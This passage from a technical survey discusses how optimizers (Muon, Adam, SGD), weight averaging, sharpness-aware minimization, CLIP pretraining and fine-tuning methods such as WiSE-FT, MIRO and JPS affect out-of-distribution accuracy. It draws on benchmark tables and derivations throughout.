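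### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a small vision transformer) from random weights on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C. The researchers tuned each optimizer by the same procedure, with 15 learning rates for ResNet-18 and a grid of learning rates and weight decays for ViT-S. "Adam" here means AdamW, and "Muon" includes SGD or AdamW for the weights that Muon does not handle. The accuracies are means over three seeds and five levels of corruption severity.

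| Network | Optimizer | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 23.2% | 27.2% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 19.8% | 24.1% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 24.5% | 27.1% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | SGD | 47.8% | 39.1% | 55.9% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.5% | 42.4% | 61.2% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
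| ViT-S | Muon | 55.9% | 44.0% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 55.8% |

SGD beats Adam by 3.4 points on ResNet-18 but trails it by 4.9 on ViT-S. Muon has the highest mean on both networks. On ResNet-18, it leads SGD by only 0.3 points, about twice the standard error, and SGD is slightly ahead on blur and digital corruptions. On ViT-S, it leads Adam by 1.7 points, about nine times the standard error.

Networks trained with Muon may score higher on corrupted images because they handle corruption especially well or simply because they are better classifiers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires each network's accuracy on clean images. If ImageNet-C accuracy follows a trend with slope 1 on the probit scale, and clean accuracy is about 70% for ResNet-18 and 80% for ViT-S, then a clean lead of 0.3 points would account for all of Muon's advantage over SGD on ResNet-18, and a lead of 1.2 points would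 account for all of its advantage over Adam on ViT-S. The results therefore establish a raw gain on ViT-S but not effective robustness.

Muon also did better than Adam in language models. Ruan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on web text and tested them on text with artificial typing errors, such as dropped or swapped letters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 39.7 with Adam and 37.9 with Muon in the 124-million-parameter model, and 33.6 with Adam and 31.9 with Muon in a larger model, which they trained only once. They left out SGD because it does not train such models well.

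A gain on clean text could also explain this result. The reduction in the smaller model is equivalent to a drop in loss of about 0.05. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and Adam in a similar model and found a gap of about 0.07 on ordinary text from the training source. The two studies trained their models differently, but these figures give no evidence that Muon helps more when the text contains errors.

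The theoretical part of Ruan and colleagues' paper explains why Muon might learn more varied features. In their model, classes form blocks of $n$, like breeds of dog. Each input has a component of size $a$ that it shares with its block and a component of size $b$ of its own. Let $\rho$ be how strongly the classifier separates blocks, relative to how strongly it separates the classes within one. They derive

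$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a=b$ and ten classes per block, these ratios are 3.3 and 11. At the same training loss, a lower ratio gives a larger average margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so more noise is needed to change the prediction. For large numbers of blocks and classes, Muon also provably has a larger margin than gradient descent, except at extremely low training loss. The model has no shifted test distribution and no spurious feature, so it is evidence about robustness to noise more than about OOD generalization in general.

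### Where SGD stays ahead of Muon

Adversarial training trains a network on images that an attack has altered slightly to raise the network's loss. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet and tested it on 2,000 images. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every type of attack in the test.

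| Optimizer | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 56.0% | 20.2% |
| AdamW | 42.4% | 2.5% |
| Muon | 48.4% | 16.2% |

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run. SGD leads Muon by 4.0 points under attack, but also by 7.6 points on clean images, which suggests that Muon's run was not well tuned. The starting learning rate was 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for the other two, and Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning at this scale before anyone can draw firm conclusions. Worst-case alterations also differ from shifts such as blur or a new hospital. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Muon's lead on ImageNet-C carries over to other kinds of robustness.

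### Sharpness-aware minimization

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The usual argument for flat minima is that a shift in the data moves the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. If the best weights for the test data are a distance $\delta$ from the trained weights, and the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction, the extra loss is about $\tfrac12h\delta^2$.

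Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for flat minima directly. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Each update has two steps:

$$\epsilon_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\epsilon_t).$$

Each SAM update moves uphill to a nearby point with a higher loss, measures the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If one minimum has zero loss and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 1, the highest losses within a distance of $\rho = 0.05$ are about 0.125 and 0.051 respectively. SAM's objective is therefore lower at the second minimum, even though its training loss is higher.

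In the DomainBed table, SAM beat Adam on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 1.3 points and 0.8 on average. The gain was larger in Cho and colleagues' own runs on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, where SAM averaged 77.1% and Adam 74.9% after 5,000 steps. But each SAM step needs two gradients. When Adam ran for 10,000 steps to match the number of gradients, it averaged 76.1%, which closed about half the gap.

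SAM also helped in adversarial training. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues measured 40.6% accuracy under attack with SAM, 37.9% with Muon and 37.7% with SGD. In another test on the same network, they found that SAM took only 12% longer than Muon, probably because generating the attacks already took most of the time.

### Averaging along one run

With a constant learning rate, SGD does not settle at one point but keeps moving around a low region of the loss. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, saves the weights at $K$ points late in training and uses their mean:

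$$\bar\theta = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k.$$

The final model is a single network, so predictions take no more compute than before. If the network has batch normalization layers, their means and variances must be measured again for the averaged weights.

In a simple case with one weight, let the saved values scatter independently around the training minimum with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the test minimum lie a distance $\delta$ away. For a loss with curvature $h$ in both distributions, the expected excess test loss is

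$$\frac h2\left(\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

With $h=\delta=\sigma=1$, averaging ten points lowers the expected loss on OOD data from 1.00 to 0.55. On ID data, where $\delta=0$, the expected loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the displacement unchanged, so it cannot correct a preference for the spurious feature if all the saved weights share that preference. It can still help more on OOD data than on ID data if the OOD loss is steeper in the directions in which the weights scatter. Successive weights in a real run are correlated, so the noise shrinks more slowly than $1/K$.

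SWAD, by Cha and colleagues (2021), adapts SWA to domain generalization. It averages the weights after every step between a start $t_s$ and an end $t_e$:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

Averaging starts when the loss on validation data from the training domains stops improving and ends when that loss has clearly risen. This excludes early weights that have not converged and late weights that have overfitted.

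### Averaging across runs

Another option is to average the final weights of $M$ separate runs. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) call the result a model soup. A uniform soup includes every run:

$$\bar\theta = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m.$$

A greedy soup averages the weights of several fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights but use different hyperparameters. It starts with the run that has the highest validation accuracy, then goes through the rest in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if adding it does not lower the validation accuracy of the average. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, a greedy soup beat the best single model by about 3 points on average over several shifted test sets, but by less than 1 point on ImageNet. A related method averages fine-tuned weights with the pretrained weights they started from.

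DiWA (Ramé et al., 2022) applies the same method to DomainBed. It averages the weights from the runs in a hyperparameter search instead of keeping only the best run. The table compares SWAD and DiWA with the SWAD study's ERM baseline, which used Adam.

| Dataset | ERM | SWAD | DiWA | Gain, SWAD | Gain, DiWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2% | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.9 points | 4.8 points |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
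| Office-Home | 67.6% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 3.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Terra Incognita | 47.8% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 2.2 points | 4.1 points |
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.7% | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Average | 64.2% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |

SWAD and DiWA both improve on ERM on all five datasets, which few of the penalties on domain differences do. The *t*-interval for the mean gain across datasets is 1.7 to 3.7 points for SWAD and 1.9 to 5.7 for DiWA. These gains shrink to less than half a point on ERM++, which already averages weights.

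Averaging weights across runs works only if the runs end up close enough together. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) independently trained pairs of small GPT-2 models and measured how far the loss along a path between their weights rose above a straight line joining the losses at the two ends. Along a straight path, the rise was 0.26 to 0.45 for pairs trained with AdamW, depending on the dataset. A loss increase of 0.45 multiplies perplexity by almost 1.6, so a plain average of such models could be much worse than either one. A path with one learned bend reduced the rise to between 0.04 and 0.06. Starting the runs from the same pretrained weights, as model soups and DiWA do, usually avoids the problem.

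Zhang and colleagues also connected AdamW models to Muon models along bent paths. On text from a different dataset, the loss partway along the path fell below the straight line between the two end losses, and they conclude that such mixtures can improve OOD generalization. But a mixture can fall below that line and still be worse than the better of the two models. If the end losses are 3.0 and 4.0, a midpoint loss of 3.3 is 0.2 below the line but 0.3 worse than the better model.

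### Flat minima or ensembling

There are two main explanations for why averaging weights helps on shifted data. According to the flat-minima explanation, the averaged weights lie near the centre of a wide region of low loss, where a shift in the data raises the loss only slightly. According to the ensemble explanation, the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of networks whose individual errors partly cancel.

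The ensemble explanation follows from a first-order expansion. If each $\theta_m$ is close to the average $\bar\theta$, then

$$f_{\theta_m}(x) \approx f_{\bar\theta}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\bar\theta}(x)\cdot(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_m-\bar\theta$ sum to zero, so averaging both sides over $m$ leaves $f_{\bar\theta}(x)$. The predictions of the network with averaged weights are therefore close to the average of the $M$ networks' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the networks' weights.

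Suppose the networks share a bias $b$, each has variance $v$ around its expected prediction, and any two have covariance $c$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac vM+\frac{M-1}{M}\,c.$$

With $b^2=0.04$ and $v=0.10$, a single network has an error of 0.14. Averaging ten networks lowers it to 0.095 if their correlation is 0.5, and to 0.059 if it is 0.1, which explains why averaging runs with different hyperparameters helps. The gains should also be larger under shifts that make networks disagree more, such as the pixelated images on which D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 varied so much. Averaging more networks does not reduce the bias $b$.

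The flat-minima explanation has trouble with how to measure flatness. Take a network with output $w_1w_2x$ and loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give exactly the same predictions, but the largest curvature of the loss is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by scaling the allowed changes to the size of the weights:

$$S(\theta) = \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho}\left[L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta)\right],$$

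where $T_\theta$ does the scaling.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested this measure on CIFAR-10 with 64 runs per optimizer. Within each optimizer, at a fixed learning rate, sharper solutions tended to have a larger gap between training and validation accuracy, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69. The relation did not hold across optimizers. Muon's solutions averaged 0.82 in adaptive sharpness, compared with 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but their accuracy gap was not comparably smaller.

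Čović and colleagues did not find the predicted correlation when they used a decaying learning rate, which is closer to normal practice and gave higher accuracy. With this schedule, Muon's solutions were the sharpest (0.71, compared with 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD), but the best version of Muon also had the highest validation accuracy (94%, compared with 92% for the other two). Sharpness is therefore a poor guide for choosing between optimizers even on ID data, and this study did not test shifted data.

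The DomainBed results also suggest that flatness does not explain the OOD gains from weight averaging. SAM seeks flat minima more directly than SWAD does, but its average gain over Adam was 0.8 points, compared with 2.7 for SWAD (the baselines came from different runs). Ramé and colleagues argued that flatness is not the explanation. Wortsman and colleagues found that a greedy soup did about as well on shifted data as an ensemble of the separate models, as we would expect if averaging helps because it acts like an ensemble.

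The evidence therefore favours ensembling over flatness as the main cause, but the two explanations overlap. Averaging weights approximates an ensemble only if the loss stays low between the networks, which requires some flatness in the directions that separate them. If the averaged network has similar OOD accuracy on a given dataset to an ensemble that averages the same networks' predictions, ensembling is enough to explain the gain there.

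### GENIE, longer training and batch normalization

GENIE rescales the step for each weight using the mean and variance of that weight's recent gradients. This is meant to make every weight contribute equally to the one-step generalization ratio, which is the fall in test loss after an update divided by the fall in training loss. GENIE also adds noise to the update and skips randomly chosen weights.

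Cho and colleagues report that GENIE outperforms Adam by 5.69%, which is a relative gain in average accuracy; the absolute gain is 3.6 points. The absolute gain ranges from 1.1 points on DomainNet to 7.6 on Terra Incognita, against baselines they did not run. In their own runs on three datasets, GENIE averaged 79.9% after 5,000 steps, 2.8 points above SAM. Training SAM three times as long reduced the lead to 1.7 points. An independent comparison with equal tuning would show how much of this lead remains.

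Longer training alone can also help. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, trained networks on objects seen in only some orientations or lighting conditions and tested them on the missing combinations. OOD accuracy often kept rising long after ID validation accuracy had levelled off, so stopping at the best ID accuracy would have missed this gain. In the experiments of Teney and colleagues, however, more epochs usually lowered OOD accuracy. Without shifted validation data, a tester can't reliably tell whether longer training will help or hurt.

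Sakai and colleagues also tuned the momentum of batch normalization, which sets how quickly the stored means and variances follow the latest batches. A better value raised OOD accuracy and made it fluctuate less during training. They report improvements of more than 20% in some cases for each of their approaches. Both settings therefore belong in the baseline's hyperparameter search.

### What language-model pretraining implies for the choice

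In language-model pretraining, the choice of optimizer seems to change how good a model is overall much more than which text it handles relatively well. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of relative generalization, compared Adam, Muon and four other optimizers on models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters. They asked whether the difference in loss between two models is the same for every piece of validation text $d$:

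$$L(\theta,d)-L(\theta',d) = C.$$

To measure this, they subtracted each model's average loss and computed how closely the remaining losses agreed across batches of text, on a scale where 1 means the models' losses differ only by a constant. In the 124-million-parameter models, agreement between Adam and each of the other five optimizers rose above 0.95 after about 2,000 steps. Agreement also stayed high under changes to the learning rate and moderate changes to the architecture. Training on scientific papers or computer code instead of web text kept agreement below 0.95 throughout, even with the same optimizer.

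If the difference is $C$ for every text, it is also $C$ for any mixture of those texts. A new optimizer would then reduce the loss by the same amount under a subpopulation shift as on the original mixture. It could not close the gap between common and rare kinds of text, which would require different training data. The sensible choice would therefore be the optimizer with the lowest ID loss for the available compute.

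This argument weakens as the shift grows. Models trained on web text still agreed closely on a similar web dataset, but they agreed less on scientific papers and code, and the pattern did not appear on random tokens. Comparing batches can also hide differences on individual words. The six optimizers did not include plain SGD.

The result is also compatible with the differences that Naganuma and colleagues found in classifiers. A classifier often trains on the same examples until it fits all of them, and different optimizers can then reach different solutions that fit equally well. A language model in pretraining mostly sees new text, so the solution it reaches may depend more on the data. For a classifier, SGD and Adam are both worth tuning and comparing on shifted validation data. For a language model, ID loss is a reasonable first criterion if the expected text resembles the training text,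 but performance on very different text needs to be tested directly.

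## Starting from a pretrained model

Optimizers and weight averaging can use only the information in the training data. Pretrained starting weights add what a network has already learned from another, usually much larger, dataset. On most image benchmarks, this raises OOD accuracy far more than changing the loss does. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for both effects on PACS, using Adam. It uses two networks, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a RegNet, a larger convolutional network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and their hashtags.

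| Network | ERM, random start | ERM, pretrained start | MIRO, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| RegNet | 51.5% | 89.6% | 97.4% |

Pretraining added 32.6 points to the ResNet-50's accuracy. MIRO, a loss that keeps a network's features close to their pretrained values, added 1.2, and CORAL beat ERM by only 0.7 on PACS in DomainBed. Some of the 32.6 points probably come from a better model overall, because PACS has fewer than 10,000 images and a ResNet-50 learns poorly from so few. MIRO's larger gain on the RegNet suggests that the fine-tuning method matters more when the starting weights are stronger.

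### CLIP's accuracy on shifted images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a text. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar than those of other pairs. CLIP can classify a photograph zero-shot, without any training on the task's labelled examples, by comparing the image with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the closest.

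*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large CLIP model has a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet, 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, 88.9% on ImageNet-R, 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, 70.0% on ObjectNet and 77.2% on ImageNet-A. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, whereas CLIP loses about 6. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is therefore roughly 6 points.

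*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP did much better than standard models on natural shifts like these, but generally no better on the other shifts in its benchmark.

### Why CLIP is robust

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the images in it, the captions, the text prompts CLIP uses at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together. Miller and colleagues had already ruled out size by showing that training on fewer images only moved networks along the trend line.

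To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting the first model from CLIP's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

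They then took a dataset that does make CLIP robust, 15 million captioned images from Flickr, and removed most of the language. They trained a vision transformer first on the images alone and then on 1.7 million class labels, which they obtained by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. CLIP training on all the captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

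Changing the test-time texts affected effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. That leaves the choice of training images as the main cause. Many of these networks had less than half the ImageNet accuracy of the large CLIP model, so applying the conclusion to that model requires some extrapolation. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports results consistent with this conclusion. CLIP models pretrained on any of six web datasets were robust, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs were not.

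### Sketches and paintings in the pretraining data

Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of CLIP's pretraining images matters. It might be their variety or their similarity to the test images. Exact copies of test images explain little of CLIP's accuracy, since its developers estimated that they raised it by at most 0.6 points on any of the 35 test datasets they checked. The median overlap between a test dataset and the pretraining data was 2.2%.

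Images in the same style as the test images are a different matter. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured their effect by sorting LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions:

1. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, images with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures or unclear cases as ambiguous.
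3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to each kind really belonged to it.
4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and discarded the rest.

They also cleaned the test sets. In several of these, at least 5% of the images were the wrong kind. They then trained CLIP models from random weights on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned test sets.

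| Training images | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training only on natural images lowered accuracy on renditions by 21.8 points compared with training on the random sample, but did not lower accuracy on natural images. With training sets from 4 to 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at around 40% of that achieved with an equally large random sample, so adding more natural images did not close the gap.

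The model trained without renditions still had part of CLIP's robustness. On the photographs in ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. More varied training photographs may explain this, but the experiment did not remove training photographs that resemble those test sets.

Models that trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper's text recommends a mixture of one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption recommends the reverse ratio.

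### What then counts as out-of-distribution

Sketches are OOD relative to ImageNet, where clear renditions make up as little as 0.4% of the images, but not relative to LAION, where they make up at least 7.9%. A model that starts from CLIP and is trained further on ImageNet has learned from both kinds of data, so researchers should specify which of the two their test set is OOD relative to.

The distinction matters little if the only goal is to classify sketches, which CLIP does well whatever the reason, but it matters for predicting accuracy on images that are rare on the web, such as slides from a new scanner. CLIP's developers found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in the pretraining data, and zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, less than a logistic regression on the raw pixels. The regression was trained on labelled digits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect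 of the shift, but 88% is low for such an easy task.

### Where pretraining gives no gain above the trend

Pretraining can raise accuracy without raising effective robustness. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a trend fitted to 78 models trained only on ImageNet. Some pretrained models were far above the trend on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none was more than 1.8 points above it, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

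Their explanation starts from a linear classifier. Suppose the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$, and the logistic loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_0$, with a suitable learning rate, then ends at

$$\hat w = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_0,$$

where $w^*$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The last term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. Imagine a classifier with an input that is zero in every daytime photograph and non-zero at night. Training on daytime photographs never changes the weight on that input, so pretraining decides what happens at night. If a spurious feature varies in the training data, however, training determines its weight regardless of the starting point.

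Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this prediction in vision transformers with altered versions of ImageNet. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when a tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, or when only the class frequencies changed. It gave substantial effective robustness when the test images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down.

Pretraining and methods for removing spurious correlations can complement each other. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 64 CelebA images, chosen to remove the correlation between hair colour and gender, made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the whole dataset did.

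### Why fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the large CLIP model on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. *Interpreting CLIP* also found that fine-tuning reduces CLIP's robustness but does not eliminate it.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace such losses to the new last layer:

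1. Fine-tuning usually begins with good pretrained features and a last layer that is random or zero.
2. The last layer's errors produce gradients that change the features as well as the last layer.
3. These gradients change the features only in directions in which the training inputs vary.
4. The last layer adapts to the changed features. In other directions the features keep their old values, which no longer fit the last layer.

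For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ and the network computes $f = v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ define the feature and $v$ is the last layer. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, and $v$ starts at 0. In the training data, $x_2$ is always 0.

Linear probing, which trains only $v$, gives $v=1$ and the correct output everywhere. Fine-tuning all the weights with very small steps on the squared error leaves $b_2$ at 1 and keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its initial value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1=1$, at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The network then computes $x_1+0.79x_2$, which fits the training data exactly but is 21% too small when only $x_2$ is nonzero.

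Stopping early would not help here, because $v$ is even further from 1 earlier in training. Kumar and colleagues similarly proved that in two-layer linear networks, fine-tuning has a higher OOD error than linear probing at every point in training if the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs vary in new directions.

### Training the last layer first

In the example, fine-tuning does no damage if $v$ starts at 1, because the error is already zero. This suggests training the last layer alone first, then fine-tuning the whole network. Kumar and colleagues compared the three approaches on ten shifted test sets, using ID data to choose settings.

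| Method | ID, average | OOD, average | DomainNet, OOD | CIFAR-10.1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Last layer, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Training the last layer before fine-tuning added 9.6 points to the OOD average and 0.6 to the ID average. About a quarter of the OOD gain came from DomainNet. Training only the last layer did worse than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely match the original data, so there was little shift for the pretrained features to help with.

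The measurements partly support the explanation. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images. But training the last layer before fine-tuning reduced both shifts more than 15-fold. Even with the checkpoint and learning rate chosen using OOD labels, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

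This method depends on good pretrained features. Cha and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights averaged 63.3% accuracy with it on DomainBed's five non-digit datasets, compared with 64.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet contains few drawings, so its features may need to change more for datasets that include them, such as PACS.

### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

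WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a zero-shot model as usual and then mixes the weights from before and after:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Unlike a model soup, this method needs only one fine-tuning run. The table shows results for a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, at different values of the mixing weight $\alpha$. The OOD average covers the five shifted ImageNet test sets.

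| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | OOD average | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 77.6% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% | 69.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% | 65.6% |

An equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) beats the fine-tuned model by 9.2 points on the OOD average and 0.4 on ImageNet. Choosing $\alpha$ by OOD accuracy would be oracle selection and would add only 0.5 points here, so $\alpha = 0.5$ is a sensible default.

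Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models helps because they make different mistakes. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was usually more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever model is better on those images.

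The method also reduces the harm from poor model selection. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. ID validation data is not a reliable way to detect such a difference, but mixing recovered much of the accuracy lost under shift with the worse learning rate.

An equal mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models scored 3.5 points higher than fine-tuning alone on FMoW and 6.2 points higher on iWildCam, even though the zero-shot model scored below 30% on both. The method requires a pretrained model that can attempt the task before fine-tuning, which rules out an ImageNet network with a randomly initialized last layer.

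### MIRO and the importance of tuning

WiSE-FT restores pretrained features after training, whereas MIRO protects them during training by adding a penalty to the ERM loss. For feature $j$, with current value $z_j$ and pretrained value $z_j^0$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma_j^2 + \frac{(z_j-z_j^0)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right].$$

The network learns the variance $\sigma_j^2$ along with its other weights. If the average squared change in a feature is $D_j$, the best variance is also $D_j$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda(1+\log D_j)$. Doubling $D_j$ therefore adds the same amount to the penalty whether $D_j is large or small, so some features can change a lot while others stay almost fixed. In practice, the learned variances were larger near the output, so the early layers changed least.

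MIRO's average gain over ERM on the same five DomainBed datasets was 1.7 points with the ResNet-50 and 12.6 points with a CLIP vision transformer, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 73.7%. But for the larger models, Cha and colleagues tuned only $\lambda$, which ERM does not have, so they did not tune ERM. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.2% for ERM with the same kind of CLIP model. MIRO's gain over that baseline is 1.5 points.

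The choice of baseline also changes how much CLIP's pretraining appears to help. ERM with CLIP is 3.1 points worse than ERM with the ImageNet ResNet-50 if the CLIP baseline is 61.1%, and 8.0 points better if it is 72.2%. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the 8.0-point gain is not purely an effect of pretraining.

Staying close to the pretrained model does not always help. Cha and colleagues tested five other methods that use the pretrained network to guide the ResNet-50, and the methods' averages ranged from 1.7 points below ERM to 0.3 above it. A stronger MIRO penalty tended to hurt the ImageNet model on cartoons and sketches, but helped the CLIP and Instagram models, which were pretrained on more varied data.

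### Updating only a few weights

Pan and colleagues freeze almost the whole network. Their method, JPS, chooses which weights to train before fine-tuning begins:

1. Consider only one linear layer in each of the last eight blocks of a CLIP vision transformer.
2. Compute the gradient of the ERM loss separately for each training domain.
3. Keep the weights whose gradients are among the largest in every domain.
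4. Discard those whose gradients vary more than average between domains.
5. Train the remaining weights with the ordinary ERM loss.

On three of the datasets, this left between about 500 and 4,700 trainable weights out of 86 million, not counting the last layer. Accuracy averaged 76.4% over the five datasets, 4.2 points above ERM's 72.2%. The gains ranged from 1.0 point on VLCS to 6.9 on Terra Incognita, and a *t*-interval over datasets for the average gain runs from about 1.1 to 7.3 points.

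Much of the benefit may come from freezing weights at all, rather than from the rule for choosing which ones to freeze. On Office-Home, accuracy generally rose as the share of trainable weights fell, including with a simpler rule that summed the gradients from all domains. JPS did better than that rule, but its lead over other recent methods is less certain. Versions that updated 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks averaged between 75.1% and 76.4%, while three competing methods averaged 75.5%.

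## Fine-tuning language and vision-language models

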